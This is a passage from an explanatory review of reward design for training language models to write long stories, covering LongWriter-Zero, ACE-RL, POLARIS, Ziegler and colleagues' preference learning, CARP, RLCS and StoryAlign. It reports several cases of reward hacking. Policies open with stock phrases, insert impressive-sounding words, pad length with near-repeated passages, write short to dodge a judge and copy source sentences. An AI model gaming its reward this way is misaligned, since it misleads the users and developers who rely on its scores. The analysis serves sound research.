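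The change made the plans much more varied. The ratio of unique words to total words rose from 0.046 to 0.136 in the plans, but only from 0.072 to 0.087 in the reasoning before them. For a chapter of *The God of the Woods*, the old planner's plan ends with the reader "eager to know what will happen next". In the new planner's plan, an officer tells Louise, who is in a holding cell, that John Paul has accused her of involvement in Barbara's disappearance. She answers sarcastically and worries about her brother.

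Readers again preferred chapters based on the trained planner's plans to those from the untrained model. A version of the planner that did part of its reasoning in vectors instead of words came second, with an average output of 193 tokens instead of 721. It also scored second on the new reward, so the systems' order by reader preference matched their order by reward score. But every trained planner in this comparison had learned from the new reward, and no readers compared the resulting chapters with those from a planner trained on the old one. There is therefore still no evidence that the correction improves the stories as well as the plans.

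## Length, repetition and format rules combined with a quality score

Gurung and Lapata trained only the planner and left the writing to a fixed model. When developers train the writer itself, they also have to account for what a user who asks for a 3,000-word story expects, which is a good story of roughly that length without repeated paragraphs. A program can count words and find repeated phrases, so developers still write rules for these by hand. For quality, they use a reward model or an LLM judge.

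Such different scores are hard to combine. LongWriter-Zero standardises each score and then averages them, ACE-RL adds a length score to the marks on a checklist, and POLARIS subtracts penalties and gives no quality score to badly malformed texts. All three use GRPO without a KL penalty, so only the scores keep the policy close to ordinary language.

### Averaging standardised scores

In *LongWriter-Zero*, Wu, Bai and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-32B, an open model from Alibaba, to write texts of up to 14,000 tokens. They took the requests from real chat logs and scored each text for length, writing quality and format.

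For the length score, another language model reads the request and estimates a suitable range. For a 3,000-word essay, this is 2,700 to 3,300 words. If n is the number of words, a and b are the ends of the range, and M is a maximum length, the score is

r_length = 1 if a ≤ n ≤ b,  n/a if n < a,  (M − n)/(M − b) if n > b

An essay of 1,350 words, half the lower limit, scores 0.5. An essay of 6,600 words, twice the upper limit, scores 0.62 if M is 12,000, the highest upper limit the estimating model may set. Writing twice the upper limit therefore loses fewer points than writing half the lower one. Following its instructions, the estimating model also turns "at least 2,000 words" into a range of 2,000 to 2,200, so a 3,000-word answer loses points even though the user set no upper limit.

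The writing score comes from a reward model built on Qwen2.5-72B. In this model, the probability that people prefer text y to text y′ is σ(r(y) − r(y′)), where r is the score and σ is the sigmoid function, so a text that scores one point higher has a 73% chance of being preferred. Wu and colleagues wanted the score to reflect fluency, coherence and helpfulness, and they acknowledge that it does not cover detailed factual accuracy.

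The format score checks that the output has one section of thinking followed by one answer. It also penalises passages that overlap in meaning, because a policy can easily reach the required length by writing almost the same paragraph again.

If a program simply averaged these scores, the one with the largest spread would dominate. Wu and colleagues therefore compute a separate advantage for each score and average the advantages:

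A = (A_length + A_write + A_format) / 3

As with Gurung and Lapata's planner, each advantage is the distance from the group's average, measured in standard deviations. Suppose four drafts have the same format score. That score does not affect their order, so the averages below use only the other two.

| Draft | Length score | Writing score | Raw average | Length advantage | Writing advantage | Average advantage |
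|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.250 | −1.00 | −0.45 | −0.72 |
| 2 | 0 | 0.52 | 0.260 | −1.00 | 1.34 | 0.17 |
| 3 | 1 | 0.49 | 0.745 | 1.00 | −1.34 | −0.17 |
| 4 | 1 | 0.51 | 0.755 | 1.00 | 0.45 | 0.72 |

Draft 3 has a much higher raw average than draft 2. Standardisation reverses their order because it gives every score the same spread within each group, whether the original differences were large or trivial. Draft 2 then has a positive advantage, so training makes it more probable and draft 3 less probable, even though draft 2 completely fails the length requirement and leads by only 0.03 on writing. A reward model could easily give two equally good texts scores that far apart, in which case training would reinforce the wrong length because of noise.

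The method works better when most drafts already follow a rule. If all of them have the right length, the length advantages are zero and only the other scores affect training. If 31 of 32 drafts score 1 for length and one scores 0, the one that fails gets a length advantage of −5.6 and the others get 0.18, so training strongly discourages the rare failure.

### Stock openings, altered copies and impressive words

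Wu and colleagues saw the policy exploit the rewards in three ways. It sometimes began with a stock phrase such as "Early morning", because the writing reward model reliably gave such openings high scores. It also inserted sophisticated-sounding terms that the reward model scored highly, even where they added nothing. Finally, it reached the required length by repeating earlier passages with slight changes, which the penalties for overlapping sentences and phrases did not always detect.

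Wu and colleagues responded with stricter checks on structure and a multi-stage repetition detector that looks for repeated patterns as well as exact copies. They report that this greatly reduced the most common exploits without eliminating them. The paper describes no rule against stock openings or impressive words. Both exploit the reward model trained on human choices, and if a rule banned "Early morning", the policy could still find another opening that the model scores highly. They suggest better reward models and regular human checks.

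They did not train a version without one of the three scores, or one that averaged raw scores, so the benefit of standardisation remains untested. They did vary the thinking section before the answer and the extra pretraining on 30 billion tokens, mostly from books.

| Version | WritingBench (1–10) | Arena-Write (Elo) |
|---|---|---|
| Imitation of long texts, no reinforcement learning | 8.08 | 964 |
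| Reinforcement learning without thinking | 8.04 | 668 |
| Reinforcement learning with thinking | 8.12 | 1221 |
| The same with extra pretraining (LongWriter-Zero) | 8.69 | 1447 |
| DeepSeek-R1, for comparison | 8.55 | 1343 |

In WritingBench, a model fine-tuned on human ratings scores each text against criteria written for that request. In Arena-Write, an LLM judge compares a model's answers to 100 requests with those of six other models. The results are given as Elo ratings, in which a 400-point lead means expected odds of winning of 10 to 1. Thinking raised the Arena-Write rating by 553 points but the WritingBench score by only 0.08.

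LongWriter-Zero's weakest area on WritingBench was literature and art, where it scored 8.4 and DeepSeek-R1 scored 8.6. In a separate test on 200 real requests, three university graduates compared its answers with those of DeepSeek-R1 and the much larger Qwen3-235B. They preferred LongWriter-Zero's answers, though they declared more ties than an LLM judge did.

### A checklist for each request

A general writing score may miss what a particular user asked for, such as a surprise ending in the style of O. Henry. *ACE-RL* (Chen, Sun and colleagues, 2025) therefore used Qwen3-235B to turn 32,000 requests into checklists, which average five or six questions each. Some questions cover explicit demands, and others cover things the user probably expects but did not mention.

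In one published example, a user describes a country where everyone wears a collar from birth as a sign that the "god king" owns them. The user says the collar has no magical or technological function and asks to explore the setting without writing a story yet. The checklist covers whether the answer explains how the country is governed, what the collar means to its people, how a dictatorship can be "benign", what happens to those who remove the collar, and what philosophical tensions this creates. No item covers whether the answer is a story or gives the collar special powers, so an answer that did both could still get full marks.

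A smaller model, Qwen3-8B, scores the answer on each checklist item, giving 1 if the item is fully met, 0.5 if partially met and 0 if not met. The checklist reward is the average of these scores. For example, an answer that fully meets three items, partially meets one and misses one gets 3.5/5 = 0.7.

For the length reward, let δ be the difference between the actual and target lengths as a fraction of the target:

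R_L = 1 if δ ≤ 0.2,  exp(−0.5 · (δ − 0.2)) if δ > 0.2

For a target of 2,000 words, any answer from 1,600 to 2,400 words gets the full length reward. Outside that range the reward falls slowly. A 1,000-word answer still gets 0.86, and an empty answer, which is 100% too short, gets 0.67. The total reward is the average of the length and checklist rewards, so writing half the requested length lowers the total by 0.07, while missing one item on a five-item checklist lowers it by 0.10.

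Chen and colleagues trained several small Qwen models this way. They compared them with models trained to imitate long texts and models whose reward was a general quality grade from the same Qwen3-8B. These are WritingBench scores on a 100-point scale:

| Training | Qwen2.5-1.5B | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen3-4B with thinking |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 44.6 | 57.0 | 72.4 |
| Imitation | 51.3 | 62.1 | – |
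| General grade as reward | 61.3 | 70.3 | 79.7 |
| Checklist and length rewards | 75.7 | 78.6 | 82.6 |

The checklist helped the weakest model most. On Arena-Write, Qwen3-4B won 39% of its comparisons before training, 60% after training on the general grade and 68% after training on the checklist and length. Human judges also preferred the answers of the version trained on the checklist and length to those of the other two.

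Chen and colleagues did not train models on either the checklist or the length reward alone. They also do not say whether the models trained on the general grade received the length reward, so the checklist may not account for the whole difference. When the weaker Qwen3-4B marked the checklists instead of Qwen3-8B, the smallest model's score fell from 75.7 to 71.3, still well above the 61.3 it scored when trained on the general grade.

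They argue that the general grade works less well because the judge gives most answers similar grades. GRPO divides by the standard deviation, so even small differences produce full-sized updates, but small differences are more likely to be noise, as in the example of the four drafts. The checklist rewards varied more within each group.

The paper reports no exploits, but its sample answers suggest a possible one. A user asked for a logical and unexpected mystery plot in the style of the novelist Keigo Higashino. After outlining the plot, the trained Qwen3-4B added a list of its merits, including the claim that "All financial twists align with realistic business strategies". The trained Qwen2.5-7B ended its outline by saying that the plot was logically consistent and emotionally engaging. These remarks add nothing to the plot, but a small model checking for logical consistency might score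 the answers higher because of them. The paper doesn't show how the untrained models answered the same request, so training may not be the cause.

### Penalties and a gate

In *POLARIS*, Rajendhran, Russell and colleagues (2026) trained a small model, Qwen3.5-9B, to write long stories. The training requests were based on 1,388 human stories of up to 4,000 words, taken from 100 anthologies. Each training run cost just under $500, including the fees for the judge.

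The judge, Google's Gemini 3 Flash, grades each story on a rubric. Six strengths, such as character and voice, earn up to 100 points in total. Ten faults, such as predictability and inconsistency, lose up to 151. The judge can also add or subtract up to 8 points for anything else. The program divides the result by 108, the highest possible total, to get the quality score q.

Three hand-written penalties lower the reward. The one for repetition is

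r_rep = min(1.5, 0.8 · [0.7 · max(0, ρ₄ − 0.08) + 0.3 · ρ_loc] + 0.4 · ρ_line)

Here ρ₄ is the share of repeated four-word sequences in the whole story, ρ_loc is a similar share within a short moving window, and ρ_line is the share of duplicate lines. The penalty counts only the part of ρ₄ above 8%, since every story repeats some phrases.

The length penalty is zero within a band around the target length. For a target of 2,000 words, the band runs from 1,650 to 2,600 words. Below the band, the penalty is 1 minus the ratio of the actual length to the lower limit. Above the band, it is the number of words over the upper limit divided by that limit, up to 1, unless the developer sets a separate maximum length. The blank-output penalty is 1 if a story has fewer than 150 words or consists almost entirely of invisible characters, and 0 otherwise.

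The quality score also passes through a gate, a factor between 0 and 1:

g = max(0, 1 − r_rep/0.8), or 0 if r_len > 0.8 or r_blank = 1

The complete reward is

r = ℓ · (q · g − 1.5 · r_rep − 0.8 · r_len − r_blank)

limited to the range from −2 to 2, where ℓ is a further factor that depends on length.

Suppose a story has a global repeat ratio of 0.20, a local ratio of 0.10 and duplicate lines of 0.05. The part in square brackets is 0.7 × 0.12 + 0.3 × 0.10 = 0.114. Multiplying by 0.8 gives 0.091, and the duplicate lines add 0.02, for a penalty of about 0.11. The gate is then 1 − 0.11/0.8, or about 0.86. If the story has the right length and a quality score of 0.5, its reward is 0.5 × 0.86 − 1.5 × 0.11, or about 0.26. Repetition lowers the reward by almost half, mostly through the direct penalty.

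The gate matters more for extreme cases. Suppose a user asks for 2,000 words and gets 300, with a quality score of 0.9. The length penalty is 0.82, which lowers the reward by 0.65. Without the gate, the reward would still be positive. The gate removes the quality score, so the reward is negative. Past a certain limit, the gate stops a policy from making up for a fault with a high quality score, as it could under a weighted sum alone.

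The three systems treat the same length error very differently. The table shows their length rules for a 2,000-word request, with M again set at 12,000 words for LongWriter-Zero and no separate maximum for POLARIS.

| Words written | LongWriter-Zero, score | ACE-RL, score | POLARIS, penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 0.28 | 0.76 | 0.70 |
| 1,000 | 0.56 | 0.86 | 0.39 |
| 2,000 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 4,000 | 0.82 | 0.67 | 0.54 |
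| 6,000 | 0.61 | 0.41 | 1 |

### Short stories and purple prose

Rajendhran and colleagues found that short stories received inflated scores. The judge had fewer sentences in which to find faults, so the policy could gain by writing less. A length penalty that dominated the reward often made training unstable, so they multiplied the reward by a milder factor. This factor is the square root of the ratio of the story's length to the target length, with a minimum of 0.15, so a story a quarter of the target length keeps half its reward.

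This factor has a flaw when the reward is negative, which can happen because faults can subtract more points than strengths add. If two stories both total −0.8 before scaling, the full-length one stays at −0.8 and one a quarter of that length gets −0.4. As printed, the formula therefore favours the shorter of two equally bad stories. The gate has the same problem because it also moves a negative quality score closer to zero. The effect was probably limited, because the untrained model's stories already had a clearly positive average score at the lengths used in training.

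Models trained towards the rubric's strengths also produced purple prose, so Rajendhran and colleagues added it to the list of faults. The final model still scored 14.5 on a separate 20-point scale for purple prose, where lower is better, compared with 15.5 for the untrained model and 6.8 for OpenAI's GPT-5.4. Human readers still complained of heavy, jargon-filled language. Rajendhran and colleagues suspect that the style comes from the original model and that light training can't easily remove it.

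Hand-written weights caused problems in testing too. EQ-Bench Longform, a test with twelve criteria, officially gives forced metaphors five times the weight of any other criterion. A model trained only to imitate the human stories wrote text so plain and repetitive that it contained almost no metaphors. It scored 41.9, ahead of the untrained model's 32.2 and close to the final POLARIS model's 45.7. Rajendhran and colleagues adopted equal weights, under which the imitation model scored 26.0, the untrained model 42.6 and the final POLARIS model 59.8.

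They also worried that training would stall once the policy's drafts all scored about the same. Each group therefore contains five drafts and the human story behind the request. The program computes the mean and standard deviation from the drafts alone and multiplies the human story's advantage by a factor that rises from 0 to 0.4 during the first 15 steps. Suppose the drafts average 0.49 with a standard deviation of 0.02, and the human story scores 0.65. Its advantage is 0.16/0.02 = 8, or 3.2 after scaling. No draft can have an advantage above 2, so when the drafts are similar, the human story has the strongest influence on the update.

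The table compares versions with and without the human stories. GPT-5.4 graded the stories on the training rubric.

| System | Quality, all lengths | Quality, 8,000–12,000 words requested | Length written / requested, same range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B before training | 18.5 | −11.8 | 0.88 |
| Imitation of human stories | −60.6 | −71.2 | 0.91 |
| Reinforcement learning, no human stories | 49.7 | 37.7 | 0.70 |
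| Reinforcement learning with human stories (POLARIS) | 52.1 | 44.1 | 0.72 |
| Human stories | 68.7 | 71.4 | 1.00 |

Most of the improvement came from reinforcement learning on the combined reward. Adding human stories made little difference overall and a larger difference at lengths far beyond those in training, but each version was trained only once. Direct imitation of a small collection of stories failed badly, as it did with Gurung and Lapata's thousand chapters. Rajendhran and colleagues did not test the reward without the gate or any single penalty, so their results support the reward as a whole but do not show which rules it needs.

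### Judges in training and testing

A policy trained to score well with one judge may also score well with a similar judge without writing better. The Arena-Write result for LongWriter-Zero is weak evidence of better writing because the judge is Qwen2.5-72B, the model from which Wu and colleagues built their writing reward model. The WritingBench judge is a smaller model from the same family. The team's test with GPT-4.1 as the judge is more independent, and they excluded OpenAI's models from it because judges tend to favour models from their own developer. In that test, LongWriter-Zero won at least 62% of comparisons with each of six other models.

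Rajendhran and colleagues later tested LongWriter-Zero with other judges, and it did much worse. On WritingBench's English requests for literature and art, Gemini 3.1 Pro gave it 4.6 out of 10, compared with 8.4 in the original paper. An older LongWriter model trained by imitation fell just as far, from 7.7 to 3.9, so the new judge may be harsher on weaker writing. But when asked for stories of 2,000 to 3,000 words, LongWriter-Zero also wrote 3.5 times as much as requested on average, with heavy repetition, although Wu and colleagues had trained it against both faults. The two teams may also have run the model with different settings, since its length score on another test, which a program computes without a judge, was 84 in the original paper and 73 in the later one.

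Chen and colleagues used Qwen3-235B both to write the training checklists and to judge Arena-Write. Their other main test, WritingBench, has a different judge but also scores each answer on criteria written for the request, so it is closer to the checklist reward than to the general grade. Both tests may therefore overstate the checklist's advantage.

Rajendhran and colleagues took more care to use different judges for training and testing. Gemini 3 Flash supplied the reward, and GPT-5.4 graded most of the test stories. The two had ranked ten other models almost identically, which suggests that the rubric gives consistent results. But none of those ten models had been trained on Flash's grades, so the agreement does not show that GPT-5.4 would detect stories that exploit Flash's preferences.

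They used Flash as the judge for their Elo rankings. They argue that self-preference can't explain the results, because Flash ranked its own stories below those of POLARIS. But POLARIS had been trained to score well with Flash, so we would expect Flash to rank it highly even if readers saw no improvement. They also repeated part of the ranking with Claude Sonnet 5, a model from Anthropic, which is a better check. The table converts both sets of Elo ratings into expected win rates for POLARIS and adds the results from two human readers, counting ties as half a win.

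| POLARIS compared with | Gemini 3 Flash, the training judge | Claude Sonnet 5 | Human readers (95% range) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B before training | 86% | 80% | 67.5% (55–80%) |
| Qwen3.5-27B, three times as large | 70% | 61% | 51.2% (41–61%) |

The training judge favoured POLARIS most, the independent judge somewhat less and people least, as one would expect if some of the improvement were specific to the training judge. The human figures may also be lower because the readers often disagreed, which pulls win rates towards 50%, and because they judged only 20 requests, more than half of them from a different benchmark. Even so, the readers clearly preferred POLARIS to the untrained model, which is good evidence that the training improved the writing.

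One request was for an extremely scary ghost story with clear internal logic. POLARIS wrote about a world in which people "must measure" rooms "in latency", and the story got an automatic score of 83 out of 100. One of the two readers gave it a 4 and said an incredible story was buried in it. The other gave it a 1 and called it "Not scary. Not a ghost story".

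## Replacing the heuristic with readers' choices

The judge that gave the ghost story 83 points applied a rubric its developers had written. A reward model trained on people's choices doesn't need a rubric, but it can learn whatever shortcuts people used when choosing, or surface features that happened to be more common in the texts they chose.

### Product reviews against 5,000 human choices

Ziegler and colleagues compared a ready-made reward with one learned from human choices. They trained GPT-2 to continue excerpts from novels by about a sentence in a "positive and happy" way. One version got its reward from a classifier trained to tell positive Amazon reviews from negative ones. The other got its reward from a model fitted to 5,000 human choices, each of the best continuation out of four. Three raters then compared the two versions on each of 1,024 excerpts, and the majority preferred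 the version trained on human choices in 77% of them.

The published samples suggest why. In one excerpt, a woman named Ailia stands up in front of a man named Gunnar. The policy trained on the review classifier continued with "I love this. I love this whole room. I'm going to enjoy it." These lines would be positive in a hotel review, but they are odd in this scene. In the continuation from the policy trained on human choices, Gunnar smiles at Ailia and waits for her to smile back.

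Its samples also mention smiles often. Seven of the nine printed samples contain one, compared with two from the other policy and none from GPT-2 before reinforcement learning. Nine samples are very few, but the pattern is plausible because a smile is an easy way to make almost any scene happier.

The 77% also warrants caution because the raters came from the same company as the people whose choices had trained the reward model. The researchers warn that such a test shows that the model fits these raters' judgments, but not that the judgments capture what matters. They also could not estimate how much the results of a second training run would have differed.

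The reward model learns from the choices as follows. If r(x,yᵢ) is its score for continuation i of excerpt x, and b is the continuation the rater picked, training lowers

loss = −log [exp r(x,y_b) / Σᵢ exp r(x,yᵢ)]

The paper prints the formula without the minus sign. The fraction is the predicted probability of the rater's choice. If all four scores are equal, the probability is 25% and the loss is 1.39. If the chosen continuation scores 2 points more than each of the others, the probability is 71% and the loss is 0.34. Only differences between scores matter, so the researchers could rescale them to a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 on the original model's text.

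They first tried the method on a simulated rater who always picked the continuation that the review classifier scored highest. With 20,000 to 60,000 such choices, the policy did almost as well as one trained directly on the classifier. Real raters are much less consistent, yet 5,000 of their choices were enough. A policy trained on 20,000 was no better than one trained on 5,000, winning 52% of comparisons between the two.

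### How far training goes beyond the rated texts

Training moves the policy away from the texts that people have rated. Ziegler and colleagues measured this distance as the KL divergence from the reference model and plotted reward against it. They used the review classifier, for which they could estimate the best possible reward at each distance. As distance increased, reward rose and the text became less natural. After two million samples, the trained policies' reward was still well below the best possible, though longer training closed most of the gap.

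The shape of such a curve is easy to work out in an idealised case. Suppose the scores of the reference model's texts follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1. Multiplying the probabilities by exp(r/β), as the optimal policy does, shifts the average score up by 1/β and leaves the spread unchanged. The KL divergence is then 1/(2β²), so

gain in reward = √(2 · KL)

Doubling the gain in average score takes four times the divergence. For example, a divergence of 2 raises the average by 2 standard deviations, and a divergence of 8 raises it by 4.

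In the experiment with human raters, the researchers adjusted β to hold the divergence at 10. The formula gives a gain of about 4.5 standard deviations, a score that only about one in 250,000 of the reference model's texts would reach, and the raters had seen 20,000 texts. The real policy will have fallen short of this gain, but the reward model was probably still scoring many texts unlike any the raters had seen. This mismatch did no harm, since collecting new choices during training brought no improvement.

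### Summaries that copied their source

Collecting choices during training did matter for the paper's other task, summarizing news articles and Reddit posts. Ziegler and colleagues gathered 60,000 choices, many of them between summaries from the partly trained policy, and refitted the reward model 19 times as training went on. In about 65% of cases, raters preferred the resulting policy's summaries to those from a policy trained only on choices between the original model's summaries.

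The final policy learned to copy most of its summary sentences from the source, 98% of them for news articles and 71% for Reddit posts. Raters still preferred its summaries to the human-written ones in 84% of cases for news and 96% for Reddit. They slightly preferred the even simpler method of copying the source's first three sentences to the policy's summaries.

Copying makes summaries more accurate. The researchers checked 30 summaries of each kind and found that 29 of the policy's news summaries and 26 of its Reddit summaries made only supported claims. The counts were 19 and 8 for a model trained to imitate human summaries, whose errors often came from swapping names or merging unrelated sentences. The instructions told raters to penalise inaccuracy but did not mention copying, so training reinforced copying as the easiest way to be accurate.

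Raters also preferred copied sentences to summaries by people, which accuracy doesn't explain. Some of the Reddit summaries were poor, including one that reads, in full, "Emma music gud yes very love magic". But Ziegler and colleagues suspect the overall result arose because some raters mainly checked whether a summary's sentences appeared in the source, which is quick to do. If so, these raters were using a heuristic that the quality checks missed, and the reward model learned it from them.

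A programming error during the same project shows how much a reward model can learn about what people dislike. The bug reversed the sign of the reward, which would normally produce incoherent text, but it also reversed the sign of the KL penalty, so the policy still kept to natural language. The result was fluent text that raters would have liked least. Raters had been told to give sexually explicit continuations very low ratings, so the policy soon wrote nothing else, even when the opening was innocent. The researchers were asleep during training and discovered the error when it had finished.

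### Scoring a story against a written criterion

Raters in these experiments make each choice by a single criterion, such as which text is happiest, so a new quality requires new raters. Castricato, Havrilla and colleagues (2022), in *Robust Preference Learning for Storytelling via Contrastive Reinforcement Learning*, tried to avoid this with CARP, a model that scores a passage against any criterion a user writes in plain language.

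CARP was trained on 1.38 million pairs of story passages and readers' critiques. One network encodes the passage as a vector, and another encodes the critique. Training moves the vectors of matching pairs closer together and those of mismatched pairs apart. To use the model as a reward, a developer writes a criterion as a critique, such as a remark on the story's vivid imagery. The reward is the similarity between the criterion's vector and the passage's vector.

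The flexible version was unreliable. Most similarity scores fell in the middle of the range, which made it hard to distinguish good continuations from bad ones during training. For some criteria the policy learned nothing, and for others it exploited the score and its text collapsed.

Castricato and colleagues fixed this by giving up much of the flexibility. They automatically sorted about half the critiques into 91 clusters, leaving out the rest because they fit none, and labelled the clusters by hand. They kept six that were easy to tell apart: family, music, accidents, religion, imagery and fighting. They then retrained CARP on 1,000 examples of each to identify which label fits a passage. They trained another version in the same way to classify a main character as good, neutral or evil.

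Twenty-five readers each saw 44 passages and chose the label that best fit each one. The table shows the share of answers that matched the intended label.

| Generator | Six topics | Good, neutral or evil |
|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 17% | 33% |
| GPT-NeoX-20B, prompted with the criterion | 49% | 46% |
| GPT-2 trained on original CARP | 53% | 51% |
| GPT-2 trained on CARP with fixed labels | 62% | 68% |

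The trained GPT-2 had 750 million parameters, less than a twentieth as many as GPT-NeoX. The paper states that readers "preferred" these stories, but they were identifying a topic, which doesn't show that they liked the stories more. One passage that aims at imagery describes a creature whose tentacles stretch "out into fishing web light". A reader can recognise the attempt without enjoying or understanding it.

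### A judge that writes out its reasons

Two projects from 2026 return to the broader question of which story is better. *Rewarding Creativity*, from a team at Alibaba, describes RLCS, which trains a large language model to compare two continuations of a story. The model reads the characters, the earlier plot and an outline, writes an analysis of both continuations and then names the better one.

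Professional screenwriters had labelled more than 4,000 pairs of stories without giving reasons, so the team asked Gemini 2.5 Pro to write the reasons. The team kept an analysis only if Gemini reached the screenwriter's verdict with the stories in both orders, which left about 1,400 examples for the judge to imitate. The team used the remaining pairs, plus others on which several language models agreed, for reinforcement learning, with a reward of 1 for a correct verdict and −1 for a wrong one. An appendix instead attributes the preference data to language models, so it is uncertain how much of the data reflects human judgment.

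On 500 new pairs labelled by screenwriters, the best judge matched their labels 68.3% of the time, compared with 62.0% for Claude Sonnet 4 and 60.0% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. A conventional reward model of the same size, which outputs a single score without an analysis, reached 54.1%, barely better than chance.

Whether 68% is good depends on how often screenwriters agree with one another, which the paper does not report. Suppose every pair of stories is equally hard to judge and each screenwriter independently picks the generally preferred story with probability p. Two screenwriters then agree with probability p² + (1 − p)², and a perfect judge, which always picks the preferred story, matches a single screenwriter with probability p. The RLCS judge is therefore close to the limit of 72% if screenwriters agree 60% of the time, but far below the limit of 89% if they agree 80% of the time.

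The kind of errors the judge makes matters more for training than the error rate. To score a group of drafts, the program picks one at random as a reference and gives each of the others 1 point if the judge prefers it and −1 if not. If the judge errs at random 32% of the time, a draft that is truly better than the reference earns 0.37 points on average instead of 1. Training would be slower but still go in the right direction. If the judge instead tends to err in favour of, say, elaborate descriptions, the errors do not average out, and training will produce more elaborate descriptions.

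The story-writing model had 72 billion parameters and had already been trained on excerpts from published novels. Human annotators compared its stories with others for 300 new prompts.

| RLCS compared with | RLCS preferred | Tie | Other preferred |
|---|---|---|---|
| The same model before reinforcement learning | 72.4% | 10.1% | 17.5% |
| Reinforcement learning with the conventional reward model | 66.8% | 12.3% | 20.9% |
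| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 59.1% | 15.5% | 25.4% |

The team also trained a writing model that differed from RLCS only in using the conventional reward model, and annotators preferred RLCS in 62.7% of comparisons. This is good evidence that training with a more accurate reward model produces better writing. It is weaker evidence that written reasons help, because the conventional reward model was so inaccurate.

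RLCS also contains a hand-written rule, which multiplies each reward by a weight based on whether the answer was correct and how confident the model was. The weight is 1.5 for correct but uncertain answers and for wrong but confident ones, 1 for wrong and uncertain ones, and 0.5 for correct and confident ones. The rule was meant to focus training on what the model had not yet mastered.

The rule can make correct answers less probable when the judge is confident in them. Suppose the judge gets a pair right eight times out of eight, four times with confidence and four times without. The weighted rewards are 0.5 for the confident answers and 1.5 for the uncertain ones, with an average of 1. The confident answers then have an advantage of −0.5, so training makes them less probable. When all eight answers are wrong, the uncertain ones again have the higher advantage. The largest judge's uncertainty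 rose steadily during training. The weights alone could have caused this, though the team takes it as a sign of healthy exploration. Annotators still preferred stories from the weighted version to those from an unweighted one in 58.9% of comparisons.

### Reward models that prefer machine-written stories

*StoryAlign* (Xia, Peng and colleagues, 2026) tested existing judges on 1,133 sets of four stories. Each set has one story marked as the best, so a random choice is right 25% of the time. The table includes four published general-purpose reward models (ArmoRM, Skywork, InternLM2 and QRM) and two versions of the paper's own model, StoryReward.

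| Judge | Best story identified |
|---|---|
| StoryReward, based on Qwen3-8B | 75.0% |
| GPT-4o, prompted | 66.3% |
| StoryReward, based on Llama-3.1-8B | 61.4% |
| Qwen3-8B, prompted | 53.5% |
| ArmoRM | 49.7% |
| Skywork-Reward, 27B | 32.7% |
| InternLM2-Reward, 20B | 21.3% |
| QRM | 14.9% |

Random guessing would score about 25%, so QRM's 14.9% suggests that it consistently prefers the wrong stories. It may be favoring stories written by machines. In 509 of the sets, a person wrote the best story and language models wrote the other three, and the existing reward models did much worse on these than on sets written entirely by machines. Xia and colleagues tested one popular method of grading stories with a language model in more detail, and it found the best story in 94% of the all-machine sets and 54% of the mixed ones.

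Both figures depend on how the researchers chose the best story. For the mixed sets, they assumed that the human story was the best and asked annotators only to confirm this. They dropped the 91 of 600 cases in which the annotators were unsure and kept the other 509 with the human story as the winner. Annotators are more likely to accept an answer they are asked to confirm than to choose it themselves from four unlabelled stories. For the all-machine sets, four language models first ranked the stories. People ranked them from scratch only if the models disagreed strongly, and otherwise checked the models' ranking. A language model's 94% agreement with the results is therefore unsurprising. The paper gives no rate of agreement between annotators.

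The training data for StoryReward has even less to do with readers' choices. Of about 100,000 pairs, roughly 6,000 compare two human stories by how many people had read them on the Chinese website Douban, a count that also reflects the author's fame and the appeal of the title. In about 30,000 pairs, the story labeled better is a human original and the other is a language model's rewrite of it. In about 10,000, two language models continue the same story, and the version labeled better comes from the model that could read the author's own continuation. Language models both wrote and judged the stories in most of the remaining pairs.

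These are hand-written rules about which story is better, applied to the data instead of the reward. The researchers checked the rules for rewrites and continuations on 20 examples each. Some rewriting instructions asked for improvements, such as more poetic language or more inner conflict, but the rewrite still counted as the worse story. The rewrites were still the most useful part of the data. Replacing them with ordinary machine-written pairs lowered accuracy from 75.0% to 69.9%, while replacing the pairs based on readership lowered it only to 73.9%.

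Such a reward model can easily learn a shortcut. Xia and colleagues first paired human stories directly with machine-written ones, and the resulting model scored below 30%. They believe it had learned to recognise superficial differences in language between the two groups.

The final model may rely on a subtler shortcut. It tends to choose stories in which a few sentences are much longer or shorter than the rest. The kurtosis of sentence lengths averaged 1.01 for its choices and 0.90 for the stories marked as best. Even when it chose correctly, the average was 1.00, so the best stories it missed must have had more even sentence lengths on average than those it found. Human writing tends to vary in this way, and Xia and colleagues suspect that the model treats the variation as a sign of quality.

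The researchers used StoryReward to choose among finished stories, not to train a model to write them. A 70-billion-parameter Llama model wrote 16 stories for each of about 100 premises, and people ranked all 16. When StoryReward and another reward model each picked a story, people ranked StoryReward's pick lower in fewer than 30% of cases. This is the paper's best evidence because it relies on people's own rankings, but it is a mild test. Picking the best of 16 samples moves a generator at most log 16 − 15/16, or about 1.8, from its original distribution in KL divergence, compared with 10 in the experiment on happy continuations. A model trained on StoryReward would have far more opportunity to exploit a tendency to score uneven sentences highly.

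### Lighthouses and galaxies

All of these rewards score one story or compare two. A reader who sees only two stories cannot tell that one has the same setting as thousands of others, so readers' choices contain no information about variety across stories.

A slight preference among readers can have a large effect on what a model writes. Suppose 1% of a model's stories are set in a lighthouse, and readers choose a lighthouse story over an equally good one 60% of the time. A reward model that predicts this preference scores lighthouse stories higher by log(0.6/0.4), or 0.41 points. Under a KL penalty with coefficient β, the optimal policy multiplies the odds of a lighthouse story by 1.5 raised to the power 1/β. Lighthouse stories then make up 1.5% of the total at β = 1, 37% at β = 0.1, and 97% at β = 0.05.

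Lighthouses are common in machine-written stories. Hamilton and Mimno (2026), in *Elias in the Lighthouse, Again?*, asked small models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and the Allen Institute for AI for 20,000 stories, with prompts such as "Write a story". A lighthouse appeared in 51% of them and a character called Elias in 26.5%. At least one of 11 words, mostly names and professions, appeared in 88.3%. The name Elias was about 900 times as frequent as in contemporary novels.

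The Allen Institute publishes the training data for its model, OLMo 3, so Hamilton and Mimno could look for the source. One of the 11 words occurred in 3.0% of the stories the model learned to imitate, 8.0% of the preferred stories in its preference data, and 10.9% of the stories used for reinforcement learning. This pattern fits the idea that training on preferences amplifies a small bias, but doesn't prove it, because the researchers did not train a model without these stages. They leave the cause open and suggest that training may favour inoffensive stories, since much of the other fiction in the data contained adult content or copyrighted characters.

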